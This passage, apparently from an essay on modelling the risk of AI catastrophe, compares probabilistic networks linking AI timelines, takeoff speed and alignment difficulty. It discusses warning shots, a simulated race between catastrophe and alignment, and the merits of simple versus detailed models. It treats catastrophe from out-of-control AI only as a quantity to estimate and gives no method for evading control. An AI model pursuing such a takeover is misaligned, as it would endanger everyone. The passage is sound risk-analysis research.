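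0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.60

It is uncertain even whether a warning shot would slow development or speed it up. In the game-theoretic model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a warning shot doesn't slow the race to build general AI unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for example because governments make them liable for damage. If competitors hold certain beliefs about their rivals, it speeds the race up. If the probability of fast development after a warning shot were 0.9 instead of 0.3, the overall probability for 2028 would be 0.84.

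The modeller also has to choose how long each step lasts. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time for one trip around a feedback loop its "generation time", and lets it change from one trip to the next. Such changes are awkward for a network with yearly steps. In the earlier example of a fast takeoff, the first doubling of research speed took six months and each later one took 0.7 times as long as the one before. Two doublings would finish in the first year, and all the others, however many there were, would finish in the second.

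Jackson and colleagues consider dated variables technically feasible but warn that they add many parameters and much uncertainty. As alternatives, they mention keeping the network static and updating it often, or simulating individual actors who respond to one another.

Gan instead uses equations in continuous time, which represent the loop between capability and research without yearly tables. In his model, AI speeds up the research that improves it, so research with the same computing power goes ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start. But Gan represents the rival developer only as a fixed limit on delay, so a warning shot that made the rival slow down or speed up would not change his results.

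### When the order of events is uncertain

Carlsmith's list records whether each step happens but not when. Bates, who first published the survey essay under the name Froolow, built a model to test whether timing matters. The model has three possible outcomes, and whichever comes first prevents the others: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment that reduces this risk to zero, or an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic.

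Froolow took the probability of each step from the average answers to the 2022 survey and assumed that AI would arrive before 2070. He then simulated the race between catastrophe and alignment thousands of times, drawing the timings at random from the respondents' answers. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 9.8% when Froolow ignored the timings. It was 6.7%, about a third lower, when catastrophe and alignment could come in either order.

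The result comes from the spread in respondents' dates. Their median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. About a fifth of the responses put alignment strictly before catastrophe, whereas a model that used only the medians would always put it after. In a further test, moving AI's arrival from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk.

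Froolow acknowledges that alignment may not be solved in a single step, and that money or expertise may limit it more than time does. Some of the probability also moved to other disasters, so humanity is safer by less than the full difference. Double counting is a more serious worry. Respondents who thought researchers might solve alignment in time may already have lowered their probabilities for the steps towards catastrophe, and the race would then count that possibility again.

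A shared cause could shrink the effect too. Suppose catastrophe would come in 2040 or 2060 and a solution to alignment in 2045 or 2065, with each date equally likely. If the dates are independent, the solution comes first a quarter of the time. If fast AI progress brings both forward and slow progress delays both, the solution never comes first. Froolow describes no variable for the pace of progress, so the 6.7% may overstate how often the solution comes first.

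### Several simple models or one detailed model

The experts at the AI risk modelling workshop described earlier broadly agreed that the field needs several models. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models built on different assumptions should increase our confidence, and that disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. They recommend averaging the results, as weather forecasters do when they give more weight to models with better records.

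Models of AI catastrophe have no such record, so modellers have to choose the weights by judgement. An average can also hide disagreement between modellers. Suppose a modeller gives a weight of 50% to the network with the original link between timelines and takeoff, 25% to the one with no link, and 25% to the one with the link reversed. The average risk is 11.0%. A single network with a weak link, where fast takeoff has probability 0.39 with short timelines and 0.31 with long ones, also gives 11.0%, though none of the original modellers believed in that weak link.

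Reporting the models side by side preserves more information. Jackson and colleagues note that models with different totals may still agree about which interventions are best, as the two versions of the three-driver network do:

| | Original link | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 11.8% | 9.8% |
| Takeoff becomes slow | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Timelines become long | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| Alignment becomes easy | 3.9% | 2.8% |

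This agreement is weak evidence because the two networks share 12 of their 14 numbers. Comparing networks built by different teams, with different drivers and experts, would be a much better test.

Jackson and colleagues also see a strong practical case for fewer parameters, and the workshop's participants doubted that sparse data justify more detail. Puy and Saltelli (2022), in *Mind the hubris*, give a mathematical reason for caution. A model with k uncertain parameters has 2ᵏ − k − 1 possible interactions. The network with alignment difficulty alone has six parameters and 57 possible interactions, while the full network has 14 parameters and 16,369. Most of these interactions may have no effect, but nobody can check them all by hand. Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, conclude that models in which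 more of the inputs and interactions matter tend to give wider ranges of results.

A small model may give a narrow range only because it holds fixed many things that are uncertain, so a wider range isn't necessarily worse. Puy and Saltelli object most strongly to large models whose users never explore the uncertainty and so report results that look more accurate than they are.

The usual reply to the workshop's doubt is that leaving something out is also an assumption. Sterman quotes Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, who wrote in 1961 that omitting a variable amounts to giving it an effect of zero, "probably the only value that is known to be wrong". This is too strong for a list of premises, because a forecaster who omits takeoff speed can still include its average effect in the probability of C. The omission removes only the dependence that takeoff speed creates between premises,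 and not even that if the forecaster conditions each premise correctly on the earlier ones.

How much detail is worthwhile therefore depends on the question. Someone who wants only the total risk gains little from the full network. It needs eight more numbers than the network with alignment difficulty alone, and adding them changes the estimate from 10.0% to 11.8%. The estimate varies more, from 7.8% to 15.7%, across plausible views of how hard alignment is, so the extra time is better spent on the evidence about alignment. Someone deciding whether to slow takeoff needs takeoff speed in the diagram, even if its probabilities are rough guesses, because the smaller network can't be used to estimate the effect of slowing it.

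Some influences will be too poorly understood to put in a table. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) recommends discussing these in words, since the most important uncertainties may lie outside a model's structure. For other candidates, the modeller can start with a rough calculation like the one for government competence. If the largest plausible effects on two premises would change the total only from 11.8% to 12.7%, the modeller can reasonably leave the driver out, but should tell readers whether the omission probably raises or lowers the result.
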